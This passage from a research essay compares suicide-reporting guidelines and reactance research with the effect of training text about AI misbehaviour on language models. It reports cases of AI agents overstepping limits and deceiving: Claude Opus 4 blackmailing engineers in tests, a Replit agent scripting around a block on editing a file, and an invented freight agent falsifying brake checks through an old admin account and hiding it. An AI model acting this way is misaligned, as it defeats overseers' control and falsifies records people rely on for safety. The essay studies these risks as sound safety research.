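Randomised trials avoid these problems, but they measure suicidal thoughts instead of deaths. WHO reports that eight trials since the Austrian study found protective effects, and that a meta-analysis found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable audiences.

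The benefit may not extend to everyone. In *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 172 patients to read either an interview with someone who had overcome a suicidal crisis by calling a crisis line or an article about an environmental campaign. Among patients with depression or another mood disorder, those who read the interview had slightly less suicidal thinking a week later, a fall of 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group. Among patients with other diagnoses, suicidal thinking rose slightly (by 0.19) immediately after they read the interview. For a short time, readers of the interview were more willing to call a crisis line but also in a worse mood. The groups were small, and the trial needs repeating before anyone concludes that recovery stories harm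 some patients.

Evidence about deaths comes mostly from observational studies. WHO describes one about a hip-hop song whose title was the phone number of the American crisis line. In the 34 days when the song got the most attention, the line received about 6.9% more calls than expected, and there were 5.5% fewer suicides. The rise in calls makes it more plausible that the song helped, though something else in the same weeks might have caused the drop in suicides.

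### What the guidelines ask for

WHO advises journalists to make suicide stories less prominent by keeping them off the front page, avoiding needless repetition and toning down headlines. It also advises them to leave out details that a reader could copy, above all the method and the place, and to avoid language that presents suicide as normal, glamorous or a solution to problems. It encourages them to report where to get help and how people have coped, because readers can also imitate seeking help and coping.

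WHO also advises journalists to avoid "committed suicide", because the phrase implies a crime and adds to stigma, which can keep people from seeking help. It suggests describing a celebrity's suicide as a preventable tragedy. WHO's advice on framing is to avoid both glorification and blame, but most of its guidelines concern what the story contains.

WHO advises against articles that contrast myths with facts, partly out of concern that readers tend to remember the myths. Research on corrections gives this concern only limited support.

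Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries to see whether guidelines work, in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*. Fourteen of the studies compared reporting before and after a country introduced guidelines. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means journalists followed the recommendation more often afterwards. For example, the ratio of 1.33 for leaving out the method would mean a rise from 45% of reports leaving it out to about 60%.

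| Acts on | Recommendation | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominence | Avoid top placement and needless repetition | 0.98 | 0.78 to 1.12 |
| Prominence | Avoid sensational headlines | 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.13 |
| Detail | Leave out the method | 1.33 | 1.15 to 1.53 |
| Detail | Leave out the place | 1.12 | 0.90 to 1.38 |
| Normalising language | Don't sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide | 1.12 | 0.98 to 1.29 |
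| Normalising language | Don't reduce a suicide to a single cause | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.33 |
| Help and coping | Give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention | 1.56 | 1.30 to 1.88 |
| Help and coping | Report how people cope | 2.04 | 0.83 to 5.03 |
| Help and coping | Say where to get help | 3.48 | 0.92 to 13.10 |

Journalists clearly got better at following three recommendations: leaving out the method, giving accurate facts and not blaming a single cause. They did not get better at following those on placement and repetition, perhaps because editors are reluctant to give up the readers a prominent story attracts. Before-and-after comparisons cannot rule out that journalism was changing anyway.

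Only three of the studies, one Austrian and two Canadian, measured suicides. Their combined rate ratio was 0.97, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.11, so the guidelines' effect on deaths remains unknown. Scotti Requena and colleagues still consider the guidelines unlikely to do harm. That judgement is sensible given the content of the advice, but the data on deaths cannot confirm it, because they are compatible with a rise of 11%. WHO is more confident and credits guidelines with lowering Austria's suicide rate. Any benefit would be hard to detect, because much of it would consist of preventing increases in suicides.

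### How the elements compare with training text

A language model does not identify with someone who has died, and it has no crisis of its own for which a story could suggest a solution. The rise in suicides probably comes from a few vulnerable people in a large and otherwise unaffected audience. For a model, the closest equivalent to a vulnerable reader is a prompt that already makes misbehaviour fairly likely, such as one in which an AI is about to be replaced. A harmful document might change what the model does in such situations without changing its ordinary answers.

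Similarity may still matter. A statement about AI systems can affect an assistant because the assistant is also an AI, which loosely resembles horizontal identification. Admiration has no obvious counterpart in AI training. A model can learn what to expect of AI systems even from stories about AI villains, whereas people may not imitate a famous villain.

In training text, the closest counterpart to a story's prominence is the number of documents that tell it. A front page attracts readers who would have missed the same story on page 20, whereas a model trains on whatever its developers include. But a prominent story is retold more often, and training on paraphrases of a description led Berglund and colleagues' models to act on it. The effects also differ in how long they last. According to WHO, the rise in suicides after a report usually peaks within three days and levels off after about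 two weeks. A model doesn't forget a story just because time passes, although later training can weaken what it learned.

The concern about procedural detail carries over best to AI training text, because instructions can give a model usable knowledge just as they can a person. Jose and Stastny's documents included facts about particular hacks, and the model trained on them learned to cheat sooner. Leaving out such facts should help when the model could not easily work them out itself. Researchers could measure the effect using the same distinction as the two celebrity figures, 13% for all suicides and 30% for those by the same method. They could train a model on detailed accounts of one kind of sabotage, then check separately whether it misbehaves more often overall and whether it favours that kind.

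Language that normalises suicide resembles a claim that any sufficiently advanced AI will deceive its makers. A reader in crisis may take such language as permission, whereas training on the claim may simply teach a model that AI systems behave this way.

Recovery stories closely resemble the documents by Tice and colleagues in which an AI considers a harmful option and rejects it. Both start with a situation that could end badly and show an alternative. The documents changed small models' test answers far more than recovery stories change people's suicidal thoughts, but test answers are also much easier to change. The stories about a friendly AI in old novels helped much less than the documents did. If that is because the AI never faced a comparable choice, an example of good conduct needs to start from the same situation as the misconduct it is meant to replace.

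## Resistance and curiosity

In the mechanisms described so far, people mostly learn something from a warning that its author did not mean to teach, whereas in reactance they understand the warning as intended and rebel against it. Forceful messages provoke reactance, but the effect is small, and much of the research cannot show whether people behave worse than they would have with no message. Nothing in pretraining seems to correspond to reactance.

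### A threatened freedom

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out reactance theory in 1966. According to *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory*, when people lose a freedom of behaviour or see it threatened, they enter a state that drives them to restore it. Suppose a 19-year-old student knows they can drink legally, and then the drinking age rises to 21. They get angry and think of arguments against the law, then look for a way to get the freedom back, most directly by drinking. The more the freedom mattered to them, the stronger the reaction should be.

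Drinking is only one way the student could respond to the law. The student could instead watch friends drink or criticize the politicians who passed it. Someone who resents a warning can also ignore it, according to PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*. In that case the warning has failed but hasn't backfired. Reactance explains a boomerang effect only when people do more of the forbidden thing, like the college men who drank more after a message told them to abstain.

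*Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* reports that Brehm thought researchers could not measure reactance directly and had to infer it from its effects. That makes the theory hard to test, because a boomerang effect cannot be both the evidence for reactance and what reactance explains. Researchers now usually ask people how a message made them feel. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, viewers rated statements such as "The message tried to pressure me" to show how threatened they felt. Their reactance score was the average of their separate ratings of anger and negative thoughts. A 2013 meta-analysis by Rains supports treating the two as parts of a single reaction.

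Some people are also more prone to reactance than others. A questionnaire reproduced in *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media* asks respondents whether a prohibition usually makes them think "That's exactly what I am going to do."

*Message effects on psychological reactance*, which combines 33 studies from 2005 to 2024, found that controlling language made people somewhat angrier than milder language did (r = 0.21) and gave them somewhat more negative thoughts (r = 0.17). If the two groups are equally large and anger follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.21 means that a random reader of the controlling message is angrier than a random reader of the milder one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

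The anger's effect on behaviour is less clear. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 health-message studies with 10,658 participants, partly because earlier research disagreed about how reactance affects persuasion. Many such studies compare a forceful message with a mild one and have no group without a message, so they cannot detect a boomerang effect. Despite its title, *Examining the boomerang effect in promoting influenza vaccination* is one of these studies. It assigned 331 American adults to a threatening message and 317 to a non-threatening one.

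### Warning labels as an attraction

The psychologist Bushman contrasts the "forbidden fruit" theory, in which a warning label makes a product more attractive, with the "tainted fruit" theory, in which the label puts people off.

Bushman and Stack tested both theories in 1996 with labels on violent television films. Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* summarises their three experiments. Warning labels increased interest in violent films, especially when the warning came from the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health. People prone to reactance were particularly drawn to the labelled films. In the third experiment, a warning label attracted more interest than an information label. The information label stated that the film contained some violence, and the warning label added "viewer discretion is advised".

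Both labels in this last comparison describe the same content, but only one tells people what to do about it. If viewers simply liked violence, the two labels should have attracted them equally. Instead, the added advice seems to have backfired, making the film more attractive than the description alone did.

The forbidden-fruit effect may depend on how the researchers presented the labels. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, list nine earlier experiments. Five found the effect, two found it only for some groups or rating systems, and two did not find it. Bushman and Stack described each film in a paragraph and printed the warning in capitals between asterisks. In another experiment, people were given a bare list of album titles and told that one was the only album declared legally obscene in Britain. Such labels stand out far more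 than the small symbols on a real DVD case, and people had little other information to judge by.

Gosselt and colleagues therefore showed 657 Dutch pupils realistic covers of DVDs or video games, with symbols of normal size in the usual places. They varied the age rating and whether the cover carried warnings for violence, sex and bad language. The age ratings made no difference to attractiveness, which pupils scored on average at 6.01 out of 10 when they were younger than the rated age, 6.02 when they were old enough, and 6.00 when there was no rating. The table shows the averages for the content warnings.

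| Pupils | With warnings | Without warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 9–11 | 6.12 | 6.45 |
| Aged 13–15 | 5.61 | 5.56 |
| More rebellious and sensation-seeking pupils of both ages | 6.09 | 6.17 |

Only the difference among the younger children was statistically significant, and it was in the direction the warnings were meant to produce. It also suggests that at least these children had noticed the symbols. An earlier Dutch experiment with the same rating systems but only written descriptions had found a forbidden-fruit effect, so the difference in materials is a likely explanation for the conflicting results. However, the pupils rated unfamiliar titles alone at a laptop, and they may respond differently to a film that their friends have seen and their parents have forbidden.

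### Curiosity about drugs

People can become curious about a forbidden thing without resenting whoever forbade it. Millisecond's *Forbidden Fruit Task* describes a card game experiment in which participants aged 5 to 79 became more curious about a card when it was made unavailable, even though nobody had lectured them about the cards.

Wagner and Sundar (2008), in *The Curiosity-Arousing Function of Anti-Drug Ads*, looked for a similar effect of anti-drug advertising. They showed an episode of *The Simpsons* to 65 final-year high school pupils, 36 of whom saw a version with four anti-drug advertisements added to the breaks. The pupils who saw the advertisements scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on an index of curiosity about using drugs and rated drugs as less risky. They also estimated that 69% of high school students had used marijuana in the past year, while the other pupils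 estimated 58%.

That last result supports the idea that anti-drug advertising makes drug use seem common. It comes from an experiment with a control group, which the national campaign's evaluation lacked. One of the advertisements even stated that drug use was rare. But pupils' beliefs about how common drug use is did not explain their curiosity. Those who thought more of their peers had used marijuana in the past month or year were no more curious, and those who thought more of them used it daily were less curious.

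The experiment has a serious weakness. Wagner and Sundar assigned whole classes, one to the advertisements and two to the control condition, so the class that saw the advertisements may have been more interested in drugs to begin with. A second study avoided this problem by assigning 28 college students individually. The 14 who saw advertisements again scored higher on curiosity about taking drugs, but not on curiosity about drug facts or about who uses drugs. The evidence is weak because a standard two-sided test would put the difference right at the usual threshold for significance.

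It is also doubtful that the index measures curiosity. In both studies it combined items on whether trying drugs would be interesting, whether drugs are fun and whether they have any benefits, but left out the items that the paper labels "curious". The advertisements may instead have made students more favourable to drugs in general. If the result does reflect curiosity, the advertisements may have made viewers notice a gap in their own experience that they could close by trying a drug once. The researchers prefer this explanation, but their studies could not confirm it.

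Some advertisements are probably much worse than others. Before the national campaign, Fishbein, Hall-Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *Avoiding the Boomerang*, asked 3,608 pupils in ten schools to rate 30 anti-drug advertisements. Five groups saw six each, and a control group saw a television programme that had nothing to do with drugs. The pupils rated 16 advertisements as more effective than this programme, six as less effective, and the other eight as about the same. Those about heroin and methamphetamine did best, and those about marijuana or drugs in general did worst. (The campaign later concentrated on marijuana anyway.)

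Pupils rated an advertisement higher the more realistic it seemed and the more they felt they had learned from it. Fishbein and colleagues advise campaigners to show the harm drugs do instead of telling teenagers to "just say no". This advice fits reactance theory, but the ratings were pupils' predictions of how well the advertisements would work, and people are poor at predicting this. Visitors to Petrified Forest, for example, believed that hearing about the thefts would make them steal less.

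### Frightening messages

The best evidence against a general boomerang effect comes from research on fear appeals, messages that describe the harm people will suffer if they ignore the advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

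Fear appeals worked better when they also told people that they were able to follow the advice or that following it would help, with an effect of 0.43 compared with 0.21. Fear appeals without such reassurance still had a positive effect on average, although some theories had predicted that they would backfire. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison. The result closest to a backfire came from messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem. Their average effect was −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18.

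Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that no one has identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. This is weaker than saying that they never do. In about 70 of the 248 samples the more frightening message did worse, though chance would explain many of these. The published figures allow a rough correction for chance. The confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.033, so the samples' results have a standard deviation of about 0.033 × √248 ≈ 0.52. The paper's heterogeneity statistic attributes 85% of the variance to real differences between samples. Then

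standard deviation of true effects ≈ 0.52 × √0.85 ≈ 0.48

If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.29, about 27% of them lie below zero. Some of that variation may come from poor methods, but many frightening messages could still do harm for reasons nobody has identified. One possible reason is a lack of confidence. *Desire versus Efficacy in Smokers’ Paradoxical Reactions to Pictorial Health Warnings* reports that smokers who doubted they could quit became less intent on quitting after seeing warnings.

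Tannenbaum and colleagues sometimes used a group that received a milder message for comparison, because not every study had a group that received no message. Fear also differs from pressure, since a leaflet can describe lung cancer in alarming detail and still leave the decision to the reader. The success of fear appeals therefore does not show that orders are harmless, but it makes it hard to believe that people generally react to strong warnings by doing the opposite.

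### Defiance in a language model

Reactance requires someone who believes they have a freedom and minds losing it. A model being pretrained on the sentence "no AI system may ever copy itself" has no plan to copy itself. It learns to predict the sentence just as it would a line from a recipe, and nothing in that process corresponds to a threatened freedom or a frustrated wish.

Forbidden-fruit effects are also hard to find in pretraining. They occur when a warning label on a film makes people more likely to choose it, but developers select the text a model is trained on. The closest thing to curiosity is that surprising text changes a model more than predictable text does, though the model does not then select more of it.

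A model can learn about defiance because people often write about it. In Genesis, and in most stories about a forbidden room, someone breaks the rule. If a story opens with a solemn prohibition, a base model should therefore predict that someone will break it. It could also answer a reactance questionnaire as an angry teenager would, so researchers can learn little about models from such questionnaires. An assistant usually obeys, but if a prompt reads like the opening of a cautionary tale, a forceful prohibition may strengthen the model's prediction that someone will disobey.

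Two results already described do not show that training on a prohibition alone increases the forbidden behaviour, although they look like reactance at first sight. The prohibition that brought out the Hitler persona appeared in a test prompt, after the model had learned to link the persona to similar words. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a prohibition during training, but they also rewarded the model for breaking it.

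Prohibitions in prompts can also fail for duller reasons. A small model may take little notice of the word "not", or naming a thing may be enough to bring it up. To separate these explanations, researchers could give an assistant one of four prompts about a product's price:

- one that does not mention the price
- one that mentions it in passing
- one that politely asks the assistant to leave it out
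- one that strictly forbids the assistant to reveal it

If the passing mention causes as many slips as the strict ban, the ban did no harm beyond mentioning the subject. If the strict ban causes more slips than the polite request, the model is behaving like a person who resists being told what to do, but it may only be continuing the text as people in its training data would.

### What would count as reactance in training

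A test of reactance in training would have to rule out imitation. Researchers could train one copy of a model on each of three sets of documents that name the same act equally often and describe it as equally common. One set would forbid the act in controlling language, another would mildly advise against it, and the third would only mention it. A fourth copy would train on none of these documents. If the copy trained on the controlling documents committed the act more often than every other copy, that would be a first sign of reactance.

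The researchers would then have to remove accounts of people and machines defying orders from the rest of the training data, as far as possible, and repeat the experiment. If the model had been imitating such accounts, the effect should shrink or disappear. If reactance caused the effect, it should persist, and it should be stronger when earlier documents had told the model it was free to perform the act and weaker when the ban applied only to some other system.

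Even that would leave out the anger. To find a counterpart for it, researchers would need to identify an internal state that grows with the force of the prohibition, then show that suppressing that state stops the defiance. An experiment on pretraining is unlikely to meet all these conditions. The case is less clear for a model trained by rewards to pursue goals, because a rule can block something the model has learned to seek. But such a model would show reactance only if the prohibition itself made the forbidden act more attractive, not if the model broke the rule just because it was in the way.

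## What follows for writers and for those who assemble training data

Authors decide what to publish about AI misbehaviour for human readers, but developers have far more influence because they decide which text a model trains on and what training comes afterwards. A 1,000-word article is about 1,300 tokens, so it would take roughly 70,000 such articles to match the smaller of the two document sets that Hu and colleagues used to change a model's behaviour. Developers can also change what a model learns from without changing what people read.

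| Choice | Who makes it | What it should counter | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish less | Author | Claims that misbehaviour is common, and usable detail | People learn less about the risks |
| Keep text out of training | Developer | The same | The model knows less about AI |
| Add documents about good behaviour | Mostly the developer | The expectation that AI systems misbehave | Possibly some general ability |
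| Rewrite accounts of misbehaviour | Either | Claims of commonness, and usable detail | Effort, and a risk of distortion |
| Tag accounts of misbehaviour | Developer | Spread of the behaviour to other contexts | Effort, and the tags leak |
| Leave it to post-training | Developer | Any of these, after the fact | Gaps where nobody thought to train |

### Should authors publish less?

Alexander Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a model trained to predict essays about powerful AI having bad goals becomes more likely to adopt such goals. Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale. If the effect was real, Turner wanted the large companies to act quickly.

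Turner does not conclude that people should stop writing such essays. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, asked in a comment for a disclaimer that any intervention should be on the AIs, not on human discussion. Turner first called this too defensive, then added a note headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", writing that self-censorship would make no difference among trillions of other tokens.

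Another commenter doubts that writing about misaligned AI could have been a mistake. If ordinary human text is safe to train on, the commenter argues, this writing does no harm, and if ordinary text is dangerous anyway, people have to discuss the danger to deal with it. The world would be better off without such writing only if it were the only dangerous text, and it has been too late to avoid it since *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This is a good argument against general silence, but it treats the danger as all or nothing. If the harm grows with the amount of text, each new article adds a little harm, though probably much less than its readers gain.

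A narrower proposal is that when a threat is new, hard to think of or especially terrible, writers should tell only the people who can act on it. There is no other text to offset the first account of a new threat, and other writers may retell it in hundreds of versions. That kind of repetition led Berglund and colleagues' models to act on a description. But independent researchers would not hear about the threats that most need work, and fewer people would spot mistakes in the analysis.

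The trading world that Baines and colleagues invented was new to their models in this way. A few contrary examples still overturned the motive the models had learned from it, which suggests that developers can train away a new tendency once someone tells them about it. But the knowledge remained, since the model could still discuss the charter afterwards. The case for keeping a working method private is therefore much stronger than the case for withholding the observation that an AI might do something.

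As an easy compromise, site owners can also publish a text but ask the programs that collect training data to skip it. Those programs can ignore the request, and copies may appear elsewhere.

### The reply that post-training matters more

Critics said that *AI 2027*, a scenario about misaligned AI, might help to bring about the misalignment it describes. The AI Futures Project replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. Claude 4, then the current model, mostly behaved like the helpful assistant its developers had trained, not like a film villain. The reply attributes even the model's faults, such as flattery, mostly to what post-training had rewarded.

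They expect pretraining to matter even less as companies spend more of their computing on training by reward, which they expect to be the source of the danger. Such training can teach a model to put finishing the task above everything else. Their example is a coding agent at the company Replit that was told not to edit a certain file. It edited the file anyway, and when the company blocked its access, it wrote a separate script to get around the block and then tried to persuade users to make the edit. Rewarding the agent for finishing tasks could explain this behavior even if science fiction in its training data played no part.

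The experiments support much of this reply. In the studies by Hu and colleagues and by Baines and colleagues, later training removed or overrode most of what models had learned from documents. OpenAI found hardly any effect in its more realistic tests.

Claude 4 is an awkward example, though, because Claude Opus 4 was the model that so often blackmailed engineers in tests. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

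- Safety training had rewarded such behaviour by accident.
- Training on other tasks had generalised badly.
- Safety training had left a gap, and in that gap the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, while the tests had the model act on its own with tools. If they are right, post-training can be the strongest influence overall while pretraining still determines behavior in the cases post-training doesn't cover.

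Their evidence against the second explanation is weaker than they suggest. They note that misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, but that experiment used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. Training on coding and other work could still have contributed to misbehaviour, which would fit the AI Futures account.

The effects of post-training can also wear off. Tice and colleagues report that further training on harmless material moved their models' misalignment rates back towards their levels before post-training.

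A developer who relies on post-training alone may fix only the problems they have seen. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on situations much like the blackmail tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but that the model misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Broader training helped, as misbehaviour in the tests fell faster when they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises, even though the tools were of no use in those exercises.

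The quality of the examples mattered even more. Examples in which the assistant only declined to misbehave left the misbehaviour rate at 15%. Examples in which it also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%.

AI Futures also makes the practical argument that if later experiments show the problem is serious, developers should clean their data, since nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing AI. Turner and AI Futures disagree about how large the effect is but agree that developers should deal with it.

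### Keeping text out of training

Filtering should work against any mechanism that operates through training text, because it removes the account itself. In the small models that Tice and colleagues trained, removing most discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices with little loss of general ability. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven standard tests, compared with 0.49 for the model trained on unfiltered text.

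The filtered model did become more ignorant. On a personality questionnaire, it gave more manipulative, narcissistic and callous answers than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the model having little idea how an AI system should behave, so that its answers were closer to guesses. Ignorance could also make a model less useful for safety work. A commenter on Turner's post agrees that an AI helping to align another AI needs to know how alignment can fail.

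A broad filter also seems unnecessary if the developer adds documents about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues found that adding these documents worked about as well without filtering as with it. They still see a case for removing narrow material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model work out when it is being watched. This concern about procedural detail would apply even if stories about AI had no effect on a model's character.

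Tagging keeps the information in the training data. In experiments, it has confined bad behaviour fairly well, though not completely. Those experiments used toxic sentences, bad answers or specially written documents, and nobody has shown that tagging works on ordinary news and research about AI.

### Adding documents about AI behaving well

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about admirable AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many covered ordinary events such as a difficult conversation with a user. They described the AI's reasons and state of mind as it, for instance, set a boundary or dealt calmly with its own mistakes. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced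 misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

These stories helped a surprising amount, given that Tice and colleagues got little benefit from old novels with a friendly AI written in. The amount of text cannot explain the difference, because the novels contained almost 30 times as many tokens as the 12,000 stories. But Kutasov and colleagues used more capable models, and their stories explained the AI's decisions, whereas the AI in the novels was often a minor character. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and they say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

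The comparison model in the first of these experiments was not trained on documents, so part of the gain may come from additional text of any kind. The comparison using the 12,000 stories is better evidence on this point because both models had trained on documents.

The gain also persisted through reinforcement learning, but this was a weak test because the tasks rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. In OpenAI's experiment, which included no safety training, the documents made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. Tice and colleagues' documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

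Adding documents may make a model somewhat less capable. In Tice and colleagues' study, the average test score fell from 0.49 to between 0.45 and 0.47, but each condition had only one training run, so some of the drop could be chance. Anthropic evidently finds the loss acceptable, because it has applied its methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in this family of tests, but the company improved several parts of its training at once, so that result does not show how much the documents contributed.

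Outsiders can write favourable text too. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook reports putting a $5,000 grant towards about a billion tokens of it, including 5,000 novels with a friendly AI as the hero. A second collection tried to avoid AI's reputation altogether by describing benevolent, angelic beings, and the prompt then identified the model as one of them. *Special Persona Training* calls the first results mildly positive.

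Tice and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind in which the model did better than one trained on ordinary web text. However, its training text had also been filtered, which lowers misalignment by itself, so the stories may have added little. Such text is useful only if a developer trains on it, and giving it to developers directly is more reliable than posting it across the web.

### Documents that make failure seem normal

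Favourable documents can also do damage that a test for misbehaviour would not detect. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) had a user reject seven answers in a row from the open model Gemma 3 27B, then gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by opening an answer key it had been told not to open or by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. It misbehaved 65% of the time, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies.

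They then trained a copy on 15,172 documents about an invented field of research in which failed attempts are normal in any long effort, especially early on. When this copy continued the same conversations, its misbehaviour rate was 39 percentage points lower, at about 26%. But when the researchers planted errors in its arithmetic, it repaired them 23 percentage points less often than the original model. It also marked 21% of correct solutions as needing repair, while the original marked 10%.

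The model seems to have become worse at telling good work from bad. If it had only become more relaxed about mistakes, it should have flagged fewer correct solutions, but it flagged more. Perhaps documents full of failed attempts taught it both to expect errors everywhere and to leave them alone, but this is a guess. The result comes from one model and one training run, and Jhaveri and colleagues report no comparable figures for documents on another subject.

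A different kind of training avoided the damage. The researchers trained another copy on the model's own correct, calmly written solutions to arithmetic problems and examples of it finding and fixing an error. Misbehaviour fell by about 19 points, a smaller drop than the documents produced, but this copy repaired slightly more errors than the original model. A developer who wants a model to take failure calmly should probably also show it correcting mistakes.

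The documents normalised failing at a task, not cheating to hide the failure, so the result does not conflict with the advice against normalising suicide or, by analogy, AI misconduct. If failure is ordinary, a rejected answer need not lead to anything desperate. A company that calls its model's deception a normal part of development normalises the misconduct itself, which these results do not support.

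### Rewriting an incident report

Some texts have to describe misbehaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of advanced models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, and it would be pointless without them because its readers need to know what went wrong. An author can still choose what else to include, as in this invented report about a freight company.

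> Original: AI caught lying again. In yet another case of machine deception, a scheduling agent at the freight company Northgate has falsified safety records. The agent had read that a failed brake check would take it out of service. It logged in to the maintenance system through an old administrator account, changed "fail" to "pass" and reset the file's date so that nobody would notice. An engineer found the change by comparing the log with a backup. It happened in 3 of 200 test runs, and no real truck was involved. Deception like this is now everywhere, and any sufficiently capable AI will lie to save itself. It is inexcusable.

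> Revised: Scheduling agent falsified brake checks in 3 of 200 tests. The freight company Northgate tested whether its scheduling agent would report a failed brake check after reading that the failure would take it out of service. In 197 runs the agent reported the failure, usually noting that mechanics need the true result to keep drivers safe. In three runs it wrongly changed the result to a pass and concealed the change. It gained access through an old administrator account, which Northgate has since closed. An engineer found the changes by comparing the log with a backup. Other companies should make the same comparison, because the file's date did not reveal the changes, and should close unused accounts. No real truck was involved. Northgate will share the exact steps with operators who need to test their own systems.

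The revised report keeps the misconduct in the headline because human readers most need to know about it. An opening about the 197 honest runs might suit a model better, but people could fairly take it for public relations. The report also keeps the old account and the unreliable file date, which other companies need to know about to protect themselves. It drops the two general claims about AI, which the original made without evidence.

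The changes do not all have the same support.

| Change | Research on people | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the runs in which the agent behaved well | Stories of coping with a crisis | Fairly good: documents about AI choosing well in the same situation reduced misaligned choices |
| Give the agent's reason for behaving well | Little direct evidence | Fairly good, but mostly from an assistant's own answers |
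| Drop the claims that AI deception is everywhere | Norm messages; advice against normalising language | Some: general statements that Claude cheats increased cheating |
| Leave out the exact steps | Advice to leave out the method | Indirect: a model learned to cheat sooner after documents that included facts about hacks |
| Put the low rate in the headline | Norm messages | None: analogy only |
| Condemn the act briefly, and before describing it | Disapproval reduced littering, but its position was not tested | Indirect: tags in front of a text worked better than tags after it |
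| Say how to prevent a repeat | Advice to say where to get help | None: it is there for human readers |

The evidence for even the best-supported changes comes from experiments with thousands of documents, so an author should not expect one revised report to affect any model. The changes are still worth making when they have no drawbacks, as here, where the revised version is also more accurate. An author should not invent a good reason for the agent's behavior, or honest runs that never took place, because that would mislead human readers for the sake of a very small effect on a model.

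A developer could make the same changes to thousands of reports, but only in the copies used for training, leaving the public record unchanged. The danger is cutting too much. A model trained on reports with the failures removed would give wrong answers when people ask what AI systems have done.
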